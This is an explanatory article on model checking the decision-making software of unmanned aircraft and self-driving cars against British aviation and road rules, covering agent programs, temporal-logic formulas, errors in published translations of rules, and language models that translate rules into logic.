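# Checking the decisions of unmanned aircraft and self-driving cars against the rules of the air and road

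## What is checked: the decision layer, the rules and the method

In unmanned aircraft and self-driving cars, software makes some or all of the choices that a pilot or driver would otherwise make. Since about 2011, researchers, many of them at the University of Liverpool, have written the decision-making part of that software as a small, readable program and used model checking to prove that the program follows selected rules of the air or road. Model checking automatically searches everything a program can do for a case that breaks a stated requirement.

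The research responds to a gap in the way regulators approve vehicles. The maker of an ordinary aircraft has to show that the aircraft is safe, and there is a well-understood way to do so. It doesn't have to show anything about the pilot. Webster, Fisher and colleagues point out in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that the maker can assume a suitably qualified crew. The regulator licenses crew separately, once they have shown that they know the rules and can apply them. In Britain the assumption extends even to taxiing. In *CAT.GEN.MPA.125 Taxiing of aeroplanes*, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the country's aviation regulator, requires an operator to make sure that whoever taxis an aeroplane is either a qualified pilot or someone trained in the radio, the aerodrome's signs and lights, and air traffic control instructions.

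When a program replaces an aircraft's pilot, no one the regulator has examined is making the decisions. British policy still requires an unmanned aircraft to meet at least the safety standards of a manned one, so the manufacturer must show that the program decides as a licensed pilot should. Self-driving cars raise the same problem. Under *The Highway Code*, the British rules for road users, a person in an officially listed self-driving vehicle is not responsible for how it drives while it is driving itself, and may look away from the road.

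Researchers can check whether a program decides like a good pilot by comparing it with the written rule book that pilots should follow. Webster and colleagues take this approach because human behaviour in general, they concede, is very difficult to analyse. For a manufacturer seeking certification, the regulator's formal acceptance of a product for its use, they would count a pass as one piece of evidence among several.

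### The two rule books

The Rules of the Air are the legal rules on how pilots fly aircraft, including who gives way, how far apart to stay and when to ask permission. Webster and colleagues worked from the British version of 2007, a single set of regulations about 15,000 words long, plus pictures. According to the CAA's *UK Standardised European Rules of the Air*, the British rules now have three parts: UK SERA, which the European Union drew up from international standards and Britain kept after leaving; the Rules of the Air Regulations 2015; and a published series of permissions and exemptions. The CAA is working to merge the first two. It also warns that the British and European versions have diverged, so two rules with the same number may differ. Anyone who proves that a program follows the rules therefore has to say which edition they used.

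Some of these rules could be programmed almost as written. Under the CAA's *SERA.8015 Air traffic control clearances*, an aircraft at a controlled aerodrome may not taxi on the manoeuvring area (roughly, the runways and taxiways) without clearance from the control tower. Other rules contain measurements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012), the legal text behind UK SERA, requires aircraft flying by sight over a town to stay at least 300 metres above the highest obstacle within 600 metres, except during take-off or landing or with special permission. Some rules require judgement. Under the CAA's *SERA.3210 Right-of-way*, two taxiing aircraft in danger of collision that meet "head on, or approximately so" must each stop or, "where practicable", turn right, but the text gives no figure for "approximately".

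The Highway Code covers England, Scotland and Wales, and mixes law with advice. Rules with the words MUST or MUST NOT restate legal requirements, and a driver who breaks one commits a criminal offence. Rules with "should" or "do" are advisory. Ignoring one will not in itself lead to prosecution, but a court may use it as evidence when deciding who was liable. Rule H2 contains both kinds, since a driver MUST give way to pedestrians on a zebra crossing and should give way to pedestrians waiting to cross it.

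The Code also changes. The published list of amendments to *The Highway Code* includes the new rules H1 to H3 of January 2022 and a September 2023 change to reflect the lower speed limit for built-up areas in Wales, which fell from 30 to 20 miles per hour. A car program with the old limit written into it would still have satisfied its old proof while breaking the new limit in Wales.

### The decision layer and the agent program

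*Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a structure that many autonomous systems share. The hardware, including the sensors and the engine, is at the bottom. The control system above it handles everything continuous, and includes the autopilot that holds a heading and the software that plots and follows a path. The decision layer, at the top, chooses what to do next. Once the decision layer of an unmanned aircraft has chosen a destination, the autopilot can fly there unaided. The decision layer acts again when the destination changes or something goes wrong.

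Very little information needs to pass between the top layer and the rest. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes a satellite system in which the control side uses readings such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, while the decision layer uses statements such as "a thruster is broken". A separate piece of software, the abstraction engine, translates the readings into statements. This makes exhaustive checking conceivable, because a modest set of true-or-false statements has only finitely many combinations, while a vehicle's possible positions and speeds are endless.

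A decision layer written as explicit beliefs, goals and plans is called an agent program. The usual design is the BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. These are technical terms; a belief, for example, is an entry in a list that the program keeps.

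Most of the studies use a BDI programming language called Gwendolen, which its designers made for verification. A Gwendolen programmer supplies the agent's first beliefs and goals and a set of plans. Each plan has three parts, as in this line from an imaginary aircraft, in slightly simplified notation:

```
+answer : { B clearance } <- -at_ramp, +taxiing, go_to_runway
```

The event that triggers the plan comes before the colon, and here it is the arrival of a new belief that the tower has answered. The curly brackets hold the guard, a condition that must be true before the agent may use the plan. In this plan, the agent must believe it has clearance. The deeds come after the arrow. The agent deletes its belief that it is at the ramp, adds the belief that it is taxiing, and passes the action "go to runway" to the control system. In each cycle, a running agent takes in messages and sensor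 reports, picks an intention, finds a plan whose guard holds, and carries out deeds.

An engineer can read the plan to see why the aircraft moved. Fisher, Dennis and Webster contrast this with neural networks, which can also act autonomously, though it is often unclear why they act as they do.

### Always, eventually and believes

To check an agent, researchers first write the requirement as a logical formula, called a property. They usually use linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a run of a program as a sequence of moments. Its two most useful operators are "always", written □, and "eventually", written ◇. The formula □¬collision means that there is no collision at any moment in the run, and ◇landed means that at some moment the aircraft has landed.

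The placing of the brackets changes the meaning of a rule. In the general case given by Webster and colleagues, □(x ⇒ y) means that at every moment, if x is true, so is y. The formula x ⇒ □y means that if x is true now, y is true from now on. If x is "taxiing" and y is "has clearance", the first formula is a sensible rule for an aerodrome. The second would require an aircraft that is taxiing now to hold its clearance for ever.

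Ordinary LTL cannot refer to an agent's internal state, so Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, added operators for their own model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). The most important, B(agent, f), is true exactly when f follows from the agent's current beliefs. Others cover the agent's goals, its intentions, its last action and what is true in its surroundings. The operators are deliberately limited to looking up what is in the agent's memory. They cannot express one agent's beliefs about another's beliefs, such as what the pilot thinks the controller thinks.

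Given a program and a property, the model checker searches for a run that violates the property. If it finds one, it reports that run to the user as a counterexample. If it checks every possible run and finds no violation, it has proved the property. Testing is faster, but it covers only the runs that testers thought to try.

### A worked example: permission to taxi

The imaginary aircraft needs two more plans to be complete:

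```
+!depart : { B at_ramp }       <- send(tower, request)
+answer  : { B clearance }     <- -at_ramp, +taxiing, go_to_runway
+answer  : { not B clearance } <- -answer, send(tower, request)
```

When the agent acquires the goal of departing, it asks the tower for clearance. If the answer gives it clearance, it taxis. If not, it deletes the answer from its memory and asks again. The property to check is that whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance. In symbols, with the agent's name left out, this is □(B taxiing ⇒ B clearance). The property comes from Webster and colleagues, who proved it for a much larger aircraft agent called the Executive.

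The checker also needs an environment model to stand in for the outside world. Here, the model is a tower that randomly grants or refuses each request. Fisher, Dennis and Webster explain that AJPF splits the run at each random choice and explores both branches. Not counting intermediate steps, it finds five states.

| State | How the agent reaches it | Believes it is taxiing | Believes it has clearance |
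|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts at the ramp with the goal of departing | No | No |
| 2 | Sends a request | No | No |
| 3 | Tower grants the request | No | Yes |
| 4 | Taxi plan runs | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Tower refuses the request | No | No |

After state 5 the agent asks again, which returns it to state 2. The checker keeps a record of the states it has visited, finds state 2 already there, and goes back to the last choice it has not yet tried. This loop covers any number of refusals, including an endless series. The property would fail only if a row had "yes" for taxiing and "no" for clearance. No row does, so the proof is complete.

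If a programmer forgets the guard on the second plan, the agent can use that plan after any answer, including a refusal. AJPF reports the run in which the agent asks to taxi, the tower refuses, and the agent taxis anyway. Tests with a simulated tower that always said yes would miss this error.

The same agent fails a different property, ◇B taxiing, which requires that it eventually believes it is taxiing. The loop between states 2 and 5 is the counterexample, since the tower may refuse forever. Researchers can prove only that if the tower eventually grants permission, the agent eventually taxis. The two results show why "always" properties need careful interpretation, because an aircraft that never leaves the ramp also satisfies the taxi rule.

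### Checking a description and checking the program

In their first attempt, Webster and colleagues used SPIN, an established model checker. SPIN accepts only its own modelling language, Promela, so they described the aircraft's decision layer in Promela and checked that description. The result applies to the aircraft's actual software only as far as the description matches it.

AJPF removes that step and explores the running agent program itself. An interpreter written in Java runs the Gwendolen program, and Java PathFinder, a model checker from NASA's Ames Research Center, runs the interpreter inside a virtual machine that can back up to an earlier state and take the other branch. AJPF adds the belief operators and the machinery for agents to Java PathFinder.

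This advantage holds only if the vehicle will run that same Gwendolen program. If a manufacturer already has a decision layer in a compiled language such as SPARK Ada, a Gwendolen version is only another description of that layer, and Webster and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate description would yield no useful evidence. The outside world has to be described either way, because AJPF can check only a single program on a single machine. Java stand-ins therefore have to represent sensors, towers and other traffic.

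Checking the program is also slow. Webster and colleagues needed milliseconds to check a rule with SPIN, and minutes or hours with AJPF. Part of the delay comes from running one interpreter inside another. The rest comes from state-space explosion, a problem common to all model checking, in which the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the system. In *State explosion*, Tripakis (2019) gives the example of ten on/off elements, which have 1,024 combined states. Every further yes-or-no belief can double the total, which is why the agents in these studies are small.

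The 2011 paper by Dennis and colleagues describes some ways to speed up AJPF, such as testing the property only at the end of each reasoning cycle and ignoring counters and other bookkeeping when comparing two states. Even so, *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) describes AJPF as particularly slow. For many purposes this is tolerable, because the checking happens before the vehicle goes into service and doesn't affect its performance in operation. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends AJPF for this reason.

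### What the proof is about

The taxi property contains the word "believes" twice, and both uses limit what the proof covers. If the tower clears another aircraft with a similar call sign and the radio software records the clearance as the agent's own, the agent can taxi without permission. The property still holds, because the agent believed it had clearance. The proof also doesn't cover the aircraft's physical movement. If the brakes fail and the aircraft rolls off the ramp, the property still holds because the agent made no decision.

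The researchers chose this limit on purpose. Dennis and colleagues in 2018 check □B¬bad, which they read as the agent never believing that something bad happens, instead of □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens". They argue partly on practical grounds that no model of the real world is exact, and that people relying on the proof will not find the assumptions buried in a very detailed one. Fisher, Dennis and Webster add that we say a person acted safely if they took account of the information they had and competently chose the safest option they could see. On this view, we should judge an agent that causes harm through a false belief differently from one that knew of the danger and went ahead, and a proof can rule out the second case.

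The comparison with people has limits. A pilot has to pass a medical as well as an exam on the rules, because knowing when to give way does not help someone who cannot see the other aircraft. Fisher, Dennis and Webster acknowledge this by separating the question of whether the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs from the question of whether those beliefs are accurate. Their method addresses only the first question.

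Joining the halves takes explicit assumptions, as a search-and-rescue example from Dennis and colleagues shows. A robot looks for a trapped person on a grid of nine squares. Using AJPF, they proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will find the person, they had to assume that the sensors detect a person exactly when one is in the same square, that the robot is always where it believes it is, and that the person stays put. The last assumption is easy to overlook, but the proof fails without it because the robot and the person could keep missing each other forever. That assumption would not hold for other road users, who move around.

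## Turning written rules into logical formulas

A model checker tests whether a program satisfies a formula, which someone must first translate from a rule written for pilots or drivers. If the translation is wrong, the tool checks the program against the wrong requirement and gives no warning. The translations are therefore part of the evidence, and most are short enough to check by hand.

Webster and colleagues began in 2011 with only three rules, which they chose because they were clear, unambiguous and relevant to unmanned aircraft. They left out rules with specific heights and distances. They say the Rules of the Air as a whole are neither precise nor unambiguous, and that some depend on likelihood, expectation or another pilot's intentions. Their success shows that logic can express some of the easiest rules, but it is weak evidence that logic can express the rest.

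### The head-on rule in 2011 and 2014

When two aircraft approach each other in the air head-on, "or approximately so", and there is danger of collision, "each shall alter ...". In shortened notation, the 2011 formula for this rule was:

```
□( B approaching ⇒ B direction(right) )
```

Under the formula, whenever the agent believes that an object is approaching, it believes that its own direction is to the right. This includes the right turn but omits other parts of the rule. The formula has no term for "approximately" or "danger of collision". Both depend on when the sensor unit reports an approaching object, so the sensor's designers decide how close to head-on an approach must be to count. The formula also omits "each". The rule keeps aircraft apart because both pilots turn the same way, but the formula describes only one of them.

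The program that Webster and colleagues printed shows another gap in the formula. When the sensor unit sends an alert, the plan for handling it first sets the agent's direction to the right and then adds the belief that an object is approaching. The formula therefore compares two entries that the same plan writes. It can still catch mistakes, such as a planted bug that made the aircraft turn right and then left again. But if a programmer left the plan out and no other plan recorded the object, the agent would ignore the alert, never acquire the belief, and still satisfy the formula. A stronger formula would start from the sensor's message instead of the agent's belief.

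Three years later, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues gave a larger agent, the Executive, a different formula:

```
□( B intruder ⇒ ◇B emergency_avoid )
```

In one formula, if the Executive believes that another aircraft is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has switched to a flight phase called "emergency avoid". The formula leaves out the right turn that the written rule requires. It also represents two other rules. One requires an aircraft's commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision, even with clearance from air traffic control. The other forbids flying so close to another aircraft that it creates a danger of collision.

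The researchers defend each use. In the new design, the Executive switches phase and a separate route planner works out a path that goes to the right and around the intruder, so switching phase is all the Executive does to follow the head-on rule. It is also all the Executive can do to avoid a collision, so they argue that it counts as "all possible measures". For the rule on flying too close, they assume that the sensors detect every intruder and that the planner always chooses routes that avoid other aircraft.

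This is a reasonable account of the Executive, but the rules apply to the whole aircraft. If the planner steered left, the aircraft would break the head-on rule and the proof would still hold, because the researchers assumed the right turn rather than proving it. "Eventually" is also weak, because an Executive that switched phase after the intruder had flown past would satisfy the formula. Under the rule on flying too close, pilots must not create the danger, but the formula applies only after the agent has been alerted to it. The apparent proof of three rules is therefore one proof with three sets of assumptions, and a regulator would need to see both the proof and the assumptions.

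### Exceptions, numbers and vague words

Near an aerodrome, pilots must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. Webster and colleagues use one true-or-false term for everything that counts as being told otherwise, including the pattern of traffic, signals on the ground and an air traffic controller's instructions. The rule conflicts with the head-on rule whenever an aircraft near an aerodrome meets another head-on. Their SPIN formula deals with this by banning right turns only if no object is approaching. Their formula for the Gwendolen agent leaves out this condition.

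Without it, the two rules contradict each other. An agent that believed it was near an aerodrome, had to change heading, had not been told otherwise and had an object approaching would have to both turn right and not turn right. Both formulas passed, so the agent can never have held all those beliefs at once during checking. The researchers avoided the conflict by how the program keeps its beliefs, and someone reading only the formulas would not know about the conflict.

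The rules often contain an unwritten exception. "In situation A do B" means "in situation A do B unless that is likely to cause a serious problem". Pilots apply the exception from experience, but a formula has to include it explicitly, so someone must define "likely" and "serious".

Some exceptions get lost on the way. The 2014 paper quotes a rule that no aircraft may fly within 500 feet of a person, vessel, vehicle or structure without written permission from the Civil Aviation Authority. Webster and colleagues included no term for permission. They did exempt taxiing, take-off and landing, which the quoted sentence doesn't mention. The 500 feet became an alert from the detect-and-avoid sensor, so the formula itself contains no distance. (They also tried a version with real distances.)

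A rule about bad weather came out too strict. It applies to an aircraft that cannot reach its destination aerodrome by radio. If the aerodrome is in a control zone and the forecast for the arrival time is for visibility under 10 kilometres or cloud below 1,500 feet, the aircraft may not set off. The formula has this shape:

```
□( at_ramp ∧ no_radio ∧ bad_forecast ⇒ □ at_ramp )
```

The second "always" keeps the aircraft at the ramp for ever, even if the fog clears or the radio starts working, but the rule only requires it to wait until conditions improve. The researchers confirm in a note that the aircraft will never taxi or take off. The formula errs on the side of safety, but it shows that an agent can pass a check without following the written rule.

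Lawyers use the term open texture for wording whose application needs judgement, such as "safe gap". Airmanship, the conduct that people expect of a competent pilot beyond the written rules, is full of it. From interviews with experts, Webster and colleagues took the requirement that a commander must "pay attention" to air traffic control. Their formula was:

```
□◇ B polled(atc)
```

No matter how long the run has lasted, the agent will at some later point believe that it has asked the radio system for news. The same pattern covers fuel, position, the planned route and other things a pilot should monitor. It is a sensible minimum for software, but an agent that checked its fuel once a day would satisfy it.

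One sentence can have several defensible translations. The requirement to re-plan a route when airspace closes, for example, was translated in two ways, both described as adequate. In the weaker version, an agent that hears of a closure must eventually believe that it has put a diversion into effect. In the stronger version, it must ask the planner for a new route, receive one and order the planner to carry it out.

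### Three junction rules in linear temporal logic

The best-known attempt to do the same for British roads is *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle* (Alves, Dennis and Fisher, 2021), which translates the first three of the Highway Code's fourteen rules on road junctions. Its formulas use another LTL operator, "until", written U. The formula p U q means that q is true now or at some later moment, and that p is true at every moment before then. If q is true now, p doesn't have to be true at all.

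Rule 171 applies where a junction has a stop sign and a solid white line. Drivers MUST stop behind the line, and should then wait for a safe gap. The published formula, with shorter names, is:

```
stop_sign ⇒ □( stop U ( gap ∧ ( gap U enter ) ) )
```

The formula is meant to require that the car stays stopped until there is a gap, and that the gap lasts until the car enters. But "always" applies to every moment of the run, including those after the car has crossed. At each of those moments another entry must still be to come, so the car has to keep entering the junction for ever. A car that stops, waits, crosses and drives home therefore violates the formula, even though it has obeyed the Highway Code.

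The formula is also too lenient. If there is already a gap when the car arrives, the part after the first "until" can be true at once, so the formula permits the car to drive straight in without making the stop that the law requires.

A version closer to the rule would have the same shape as the taxi property:

```
□( enter ∧ stop_sign ⇒ has_stopped ∧ gap )
```

A car may enter a junction with a stop sign only if it has already stopped there and there is a safe gap. This rule allows the car to wait forever, but not to enter without stopping.

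Rule 172 requires drivers to give way to traffic on the main road when they come out of a junction with broken white lines. The formula is:

```
□( on_road ∧ enter ∧ ( ( broken_lines ∨ give_way_sign ) ⇒ give_way ) )
```

The "and" after "enter" should be "implies". As printed, the formula requires the car to be on the road and entering a junction at every moment, so a parked car breaks it. The explanation beside the formula correctly starts with "when", but the formula doesn't match it. Changing the symbol is not quite enough, because the car would then have to give way at the very moment it enters, whether or not anything was coming.

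Rule 170 tells drivers to watch out for other road users, to give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and not to join a road until there is a safe gap. It became two formulas:

```
□( watch ∧ ¬crossing ∧ gap ⇒ ( gap ∧ ¬crossing ) U enter )
□( watch ∧ crossing ⇒ give_way )
```

Under the first formula, once the car has looked and found the way clear, nobody may cross until it has entered, which puts a duty on everyone else. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb at the last moment and the car brakes, the formula is false even though the car has behaved perfectly.

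Both formulas also begin with "watch" as a condition, when looking should be a duty. A car that never looks satisfies them both, even if it drives into the junction while someone is crossing. The translation also loses the difference between "should" in rule 170 and "MUST" in rules 171 and 172, since all three became "always".

These faults don't necessarily affect the team's proofs, because Alves and colleagues verified 30 properties of a model and an agent that they based on the formulas. But *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) reprints the formulas for rules 171 and 172 unchanged.

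A smaller slip appears in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the technical report in which Webster, Fisher and colleagues described their 2011 work at greater length. The formula there for taxi clearance is:

```
□( B taxiing ⇒ ¬B clearance )
```

With the stray "not", the formula allows an aircraft to taxi only if it does not believe it has permission. The "not" is absent from the conference paper and from the report's versions of the formula for two other model checkers. A correct agent would have failed the negated formula, but the reported result was a pass, so the error was almost certainly made when the report was typed up. A regulator should still ask for the model checker's input file.

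Researchers can catch most of these mistakes with little effort by testing the formula before they check a program. They write down a few short runs that plainly obey the rule and a few that plainly break it, then see whether the formula sorts them correctly. The car that stops, crosses and drives home would have exposed the problem with rule 171 in minutes. Researchers can also test formulas on recorded traffic. According to Schwammberger and Alves, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) tested its formulas for dual carriageways on a public dataset.

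### Richer logics

Even with correct brackets, plain LTL cannot express distances, durations, permissions or priorities. Researchers have tried several notations that can, and the table applies each to the stop-sign rule. The entries for metric, higher-order and deontic logic are illustrations, because the studies described below used those logics for rules from outside Britain.

| Method | What it adds to LTL | Rule 171, roughly | What people still have to decide |
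|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial logic with timed automata | Places, lengths and clocks | There is a stop sign ahead, and then enough free space on the junction | How much space is enough, and how long each check takes |
| Metric temporal logic | Deadlines and durations | A car that enters was at a standstill within the last ten seconds | The ten seconds |
| Higher-order logic | General mathematics | An equation defines a safe gap, and theorems follow from it | The equation |
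| Defeasible deontic logic | Duties, permissions and priorities | Entering without stopping is forbidden, unless a stronger rule permits it | Which rule is stronger |
| Prolog | Labels such as "must" and "should" | A car that wants to enter must stop and should wait for a gap | Which label fits, and what a gap is |
| Logical English | Rules in near-ordinary sentences | A vehicle can enter if it has stopped and there is a gap | What a gap is |

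Schwammberger and Alves developed the spatial logic because a "safe gap" is about space, and the earlier formulas had treated it as either true or false. Their formulas describe what lies along the road in order. For a car waiting to cross, the pattern is the car itself, then possibly some free lane, then free space on the junction at least as long as the car. This is much more informative than the word "gap", but the formula has no term for the speed of the next approaching vehicle. In *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, Alves and Schwammberger (2022) accept that the right size for the gap depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes, and leave this to future work.

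Pedestrians are even harder to represent because the model has lanes and junctions but no pavements, so it cannot show someone walking up to the kerb. Schwammberger and Alves instead treat a pedestrian as a fixed object that blocks the road like a temporary crossing. The object is the same whether the person is already on the crossing or about to step onto it, even though Rule H2 treats those two cases differently.

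The same researchers represent the order of events with timed automata, which are diagrams of states with clocks attached. The car moves from "away from the junction" to "at the junction" to "on the junction", so the problem of endless re-entry doesn't arise. Each check takes between t₁ and t₂ units of time, but the 2022 paper gives no values for either.

Alves and colleagues had set numerical time limits in their own timed model the year before. They reasoned that a car has to look in two directions at a T-junction and three at a crossroads, and that it may find the junction busy after a single look. They then added one or two time units for the car to act. They acknowledge that the limits are "not taken from any Highway Code", and that modellers have to extract such assumptions from rules written for people, who already know that waiting should take a reasonable time.

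Whoever formalizes a rule has to invent numbers like these, but someone with legal knowledge should approve them. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, recommends that legal experts validate the formal rules so that any added threshold would stand up in law.

Metric temporal logic adds time bounds to the LTL operators, so "eventually" can become "within five seconds". This would fix one weakness of the 2014 head-on formula if aviation experts could agree on the number. Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues used this logic for German motorway rules, and it can also express the German rules for intersections, according to *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024). In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) describe their method as four steps: extract the rules,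 make them concrete, define the basic terms and write the formulas. Most of the legal judgement is made in the second step, before any formulas are written.

Higher-order logic is more powerful because it lets researchers reason about real-valued positions and speeds and prove general theorems about them. Albert Rizaldi and Matthias Althoff used it for parts of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Rizaldi and other colleagues later formalised three German overtaking rules using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Zin and colleagues count this as proof that the approach works, but note that it relied heavily on experts writing everything by hand.

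Defeasible deontic logic handles rules with exceptions. "Deontic" means that it has operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. "Defeasible" means that a conclusion stands only until a stronger rule defeats it. Alves and Schwammberger give an example. Cars must stop at a red light, but in many countries a green arrow allows them to turn anyway if there is room. In LTL, one has to add "and there is no green arrow" to the red-light formula, and change it again for every further exception. In defeasible logic, the two rules stay separate, and the green-arrow rule is ranked above the red-light rule.

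Hanif Bhuiyan and colleagues applied this logic to overtaking rules in Queensland, Australia. They used priorities to settle conflicts between rules and asked experts to judge the results of simulated manoeuvres. This approach requires a ranking of the rules, and Alves and Schwammberger doubt that anyone can fix one for all situations.

Each of these projects covers only some of the rules. In 2020, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* found no comprehensive formal set of traffic rules. In 2025, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* still described encoding a whole traffic code as arduous, and noted that researchers often start with a subset, such as the rules for motorway driving.

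### The Rules of the Road Advisor

For *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) analysed all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand and produced 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They skipped rules that make no sense for a driverless car, such as the one against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility, and split others into several parts.

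The Rules of the Road Advisor is a program that recommends actions to a car but doesn't drive it. The car sends it lists of beliefs and intentions, along with a context, which is either standard driving or an emergency. The Advisor finds every rule whose conditions all appear in those lists and returns the recommended actions, each labelled "must" or "should". In one example, a car has driven out of fog with its fog lights on, and the result is that it must turn them off. In another test, a query took about a thousandth of a second.

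This design preserves the difference between law and advice, which the LTL formulas lost, so the choice is usually easy when a "must" conflicts with a "should". An engineer can also trace each Prolog rule back to a numbered rule in the Code. But the design lacks LTL's time operators, so the Advisor's output applies only to a single moment and the car has to query it repeatedly.

The translation still involves judgement. Under rule 226, drivers must use headlights when visibility is seriously reduced and "may also" use fog lights. In Prolog this became:

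```
rule(r226a, standard, [visibilitySeriouslyReduced], [],
     [must-headlights_on, should-fog_lights_on]).
```

The Advisor has no label for "may", so a permission has become a recommendation. A car that follows all the advice will always switch on its fog lights in these conditions, although the Code leaves the choice to the driver. This does little harm here, but the difference between "you may go" and "you should go" could matter a good deal elsewhere.

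Collenette and colleagues also noticed an unwritten order of precedence in the Code. A police officer directing traffic overrides temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override the everyday rules. They did not build this order into the Advisor, and the program doesn't check whether its recommendations conflict, so the car has to resolve any conflicts.

Vague duties stay vague when they are turned into formulas. In the fog example, the Advisor's output was that the car must drive with care and show consideration for others, with no detail on how. A simulation tested the practical effect with two cars. One followed all the advice, and the other, called "morally bankrupt" in the paper, obeyed only the "must" items. The second car stopped at red lights, but it stayed in the outer lane after overtaking and turned right in front of oncoming traffic.

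The researchers would have failed the car in a driving test. On their reading, its dangerous turn broke the legal duties of care and consideration. The car had no means of translating those duties into actions without the specific "should" rules, such as waiting for a gap before turning. A manufacturer that formalised only the binding rules, because they are the law, would leave out much of what a car needs to drive lawfully.

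### Prakken's challenge and the Digital Highway Code

In 2017 Henry Prakken examined the difficulties that Dutch traffic law creates for self-driving cars. According to Collenette and colleagues, he considered three approaches: designing a system so that it is guaranteed to comply, building models of traffic that include the rules, and training a system to comply. He concluded that the rules need to be formalised, but wanted researchers to focus more on "safe and anticipatory" driving and less on moral dilemmas about whom to hit.

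The formulas above handle anticipation worst. The Advisor leaves anticipation to the car. It supplies the relevant rules and makes no decision.

In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) separate detecting a possible offence from judging it. They wrote the junction rules, 170 to 183, in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into Prolog. They split rule 171 into two steps. A vehicle approaching a stop sign first stops, then checks whether it can enter the junction, where "can" means "has permission to".

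In their simulation, a roadside monitor records a potential violation if a vehicle facing a red light isn't stationary. A second component, the validator, then uses information the monitor lacks to classify the violation. It excuses an ambulance, which may pass a red light provided it doesn't cause an accident, but treats the violation as punishable if the vehicle is an ordinary car. Handling exceptions separately keeps the basic rule short and is closer to how traffic law works for people. As printed, though, the monitor's rule has no condition about crossing the line, so a car still braking towards the light would count as a potential offender.

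The authors want human and machine drivers to share one text, so they try to keep the logical version as close as possible to the original. They admit that phrases such as "take extra care" need extra rules to supply the common sense that people use to interpret them. Somebody still has to write those rules, but the restricted English makes them easy for a lawyer to read, which is an advantage over the formulas for rules 170 to 172.

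Several of these researchers are working towards a machine-readable version of the rules, which they call a Digital Highway Code. Alves and colleagues note that governments would like to change the existing Code as little as possible, but autonomous vehicles may need new rules. They suggest that a counterexample from a model checker could help policymakers decide whether to change a rule, such as one about pedestrians.

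Alves and Schwammberger propose a way to turn written rules into digital ones. A person first draws the rule as a flow chart, then adds spatial formulas and clocks to turn it into a timed automaton. A model checker runs several automata in parallel to look for conflicts, and the rules then go into a BDI agent. By 2022 they had drawn up automata for rules 170 and 171 but had not yet run the model checker on them.

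They also list problems that no notation will solve. Some rules are pointless for a machine, such as the ban on using a phone at the wheel. Others assume working equipment, and a car that strictly obeys a broken traffic light may wait indefinitely. A human driver guesses what a sign covered in graffiti means, but a Digital Highway Code would have to specify what the car should do.

### Language models as translators

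Writing formulas by hand is slow and error-prone, so researchers have tried to automate it. Early systems matched sentences to standard patterns, and later ones used neural networks trained on pairs of sentences and formulas. Large language models are now the most common approach and do better than the earlier neural translators on shared tests, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026).

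TR2MTL, an early system for traffic rules, used language models to turn German rules and parts of the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports that it reached 72.91% accuracy with GPT-4 and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

Zin and colleagues ran a harder test in 2026. They took twenty rules from German court decisions about one road marking, the solid white line, and deliberately kept the courts' vague phrasing. They asked GPT-4.1 to translate each rule into Prolog in three ways, and gave it a list of 60 existing terms to reuse where possible.

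| Input and prompt | Correct translations out of 20 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language, with 19 worked examples | 12 | 60% |
| Simplified "Logical English" style, with 19 worked examples | 11 | 55% |
| Plain language, with a four-stage prompt and no examples | 15 | 75% |

The four-stage prompt makes the model do some of the work that a human translator does without writing it down. The model identifies who must do what and under which conditions, describes the traffic scene in full, writes the Prolog, and explains the result. For example, one rule forbids drivers on a road with a solid white line from using the oncoming lane to overtake. The model has to add the unstated facts that such a road has at least two lanes and that the line separates opposing traffic. It also has to limit the ban to overtaking in the oncoming lane, because overtaking itself may be legal.

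The gap between the best method and plain translation is three rules out of twenty, so the ranking could easily change with a different set. Surprisingly, simplified English did not help, although its purpose is to remove ambiguity. GPT-4.1 was already an old model when the paper appeared, and newer ones may well do better. The paper also leaves for later the problem of checking whether a new term invented by the model duplicates an existing one. Two names for the same thing could stop two rules from interacting.

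Even a much higher score would leave errors to find. Zin and colleagues have the model print the original rule, the scene, the code and a short explanation so that an expert can compare them. That will help, but the human-written formula for rule 172 appeared directly above a sensible English explanation, and its wrong "and" was still published twice. Testing the formula on example runs that obey or break the rule is a better check, and it works equally well whether a person or a language model wrote the formula.

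## Model checking aircraft agents against the Rules of the Air

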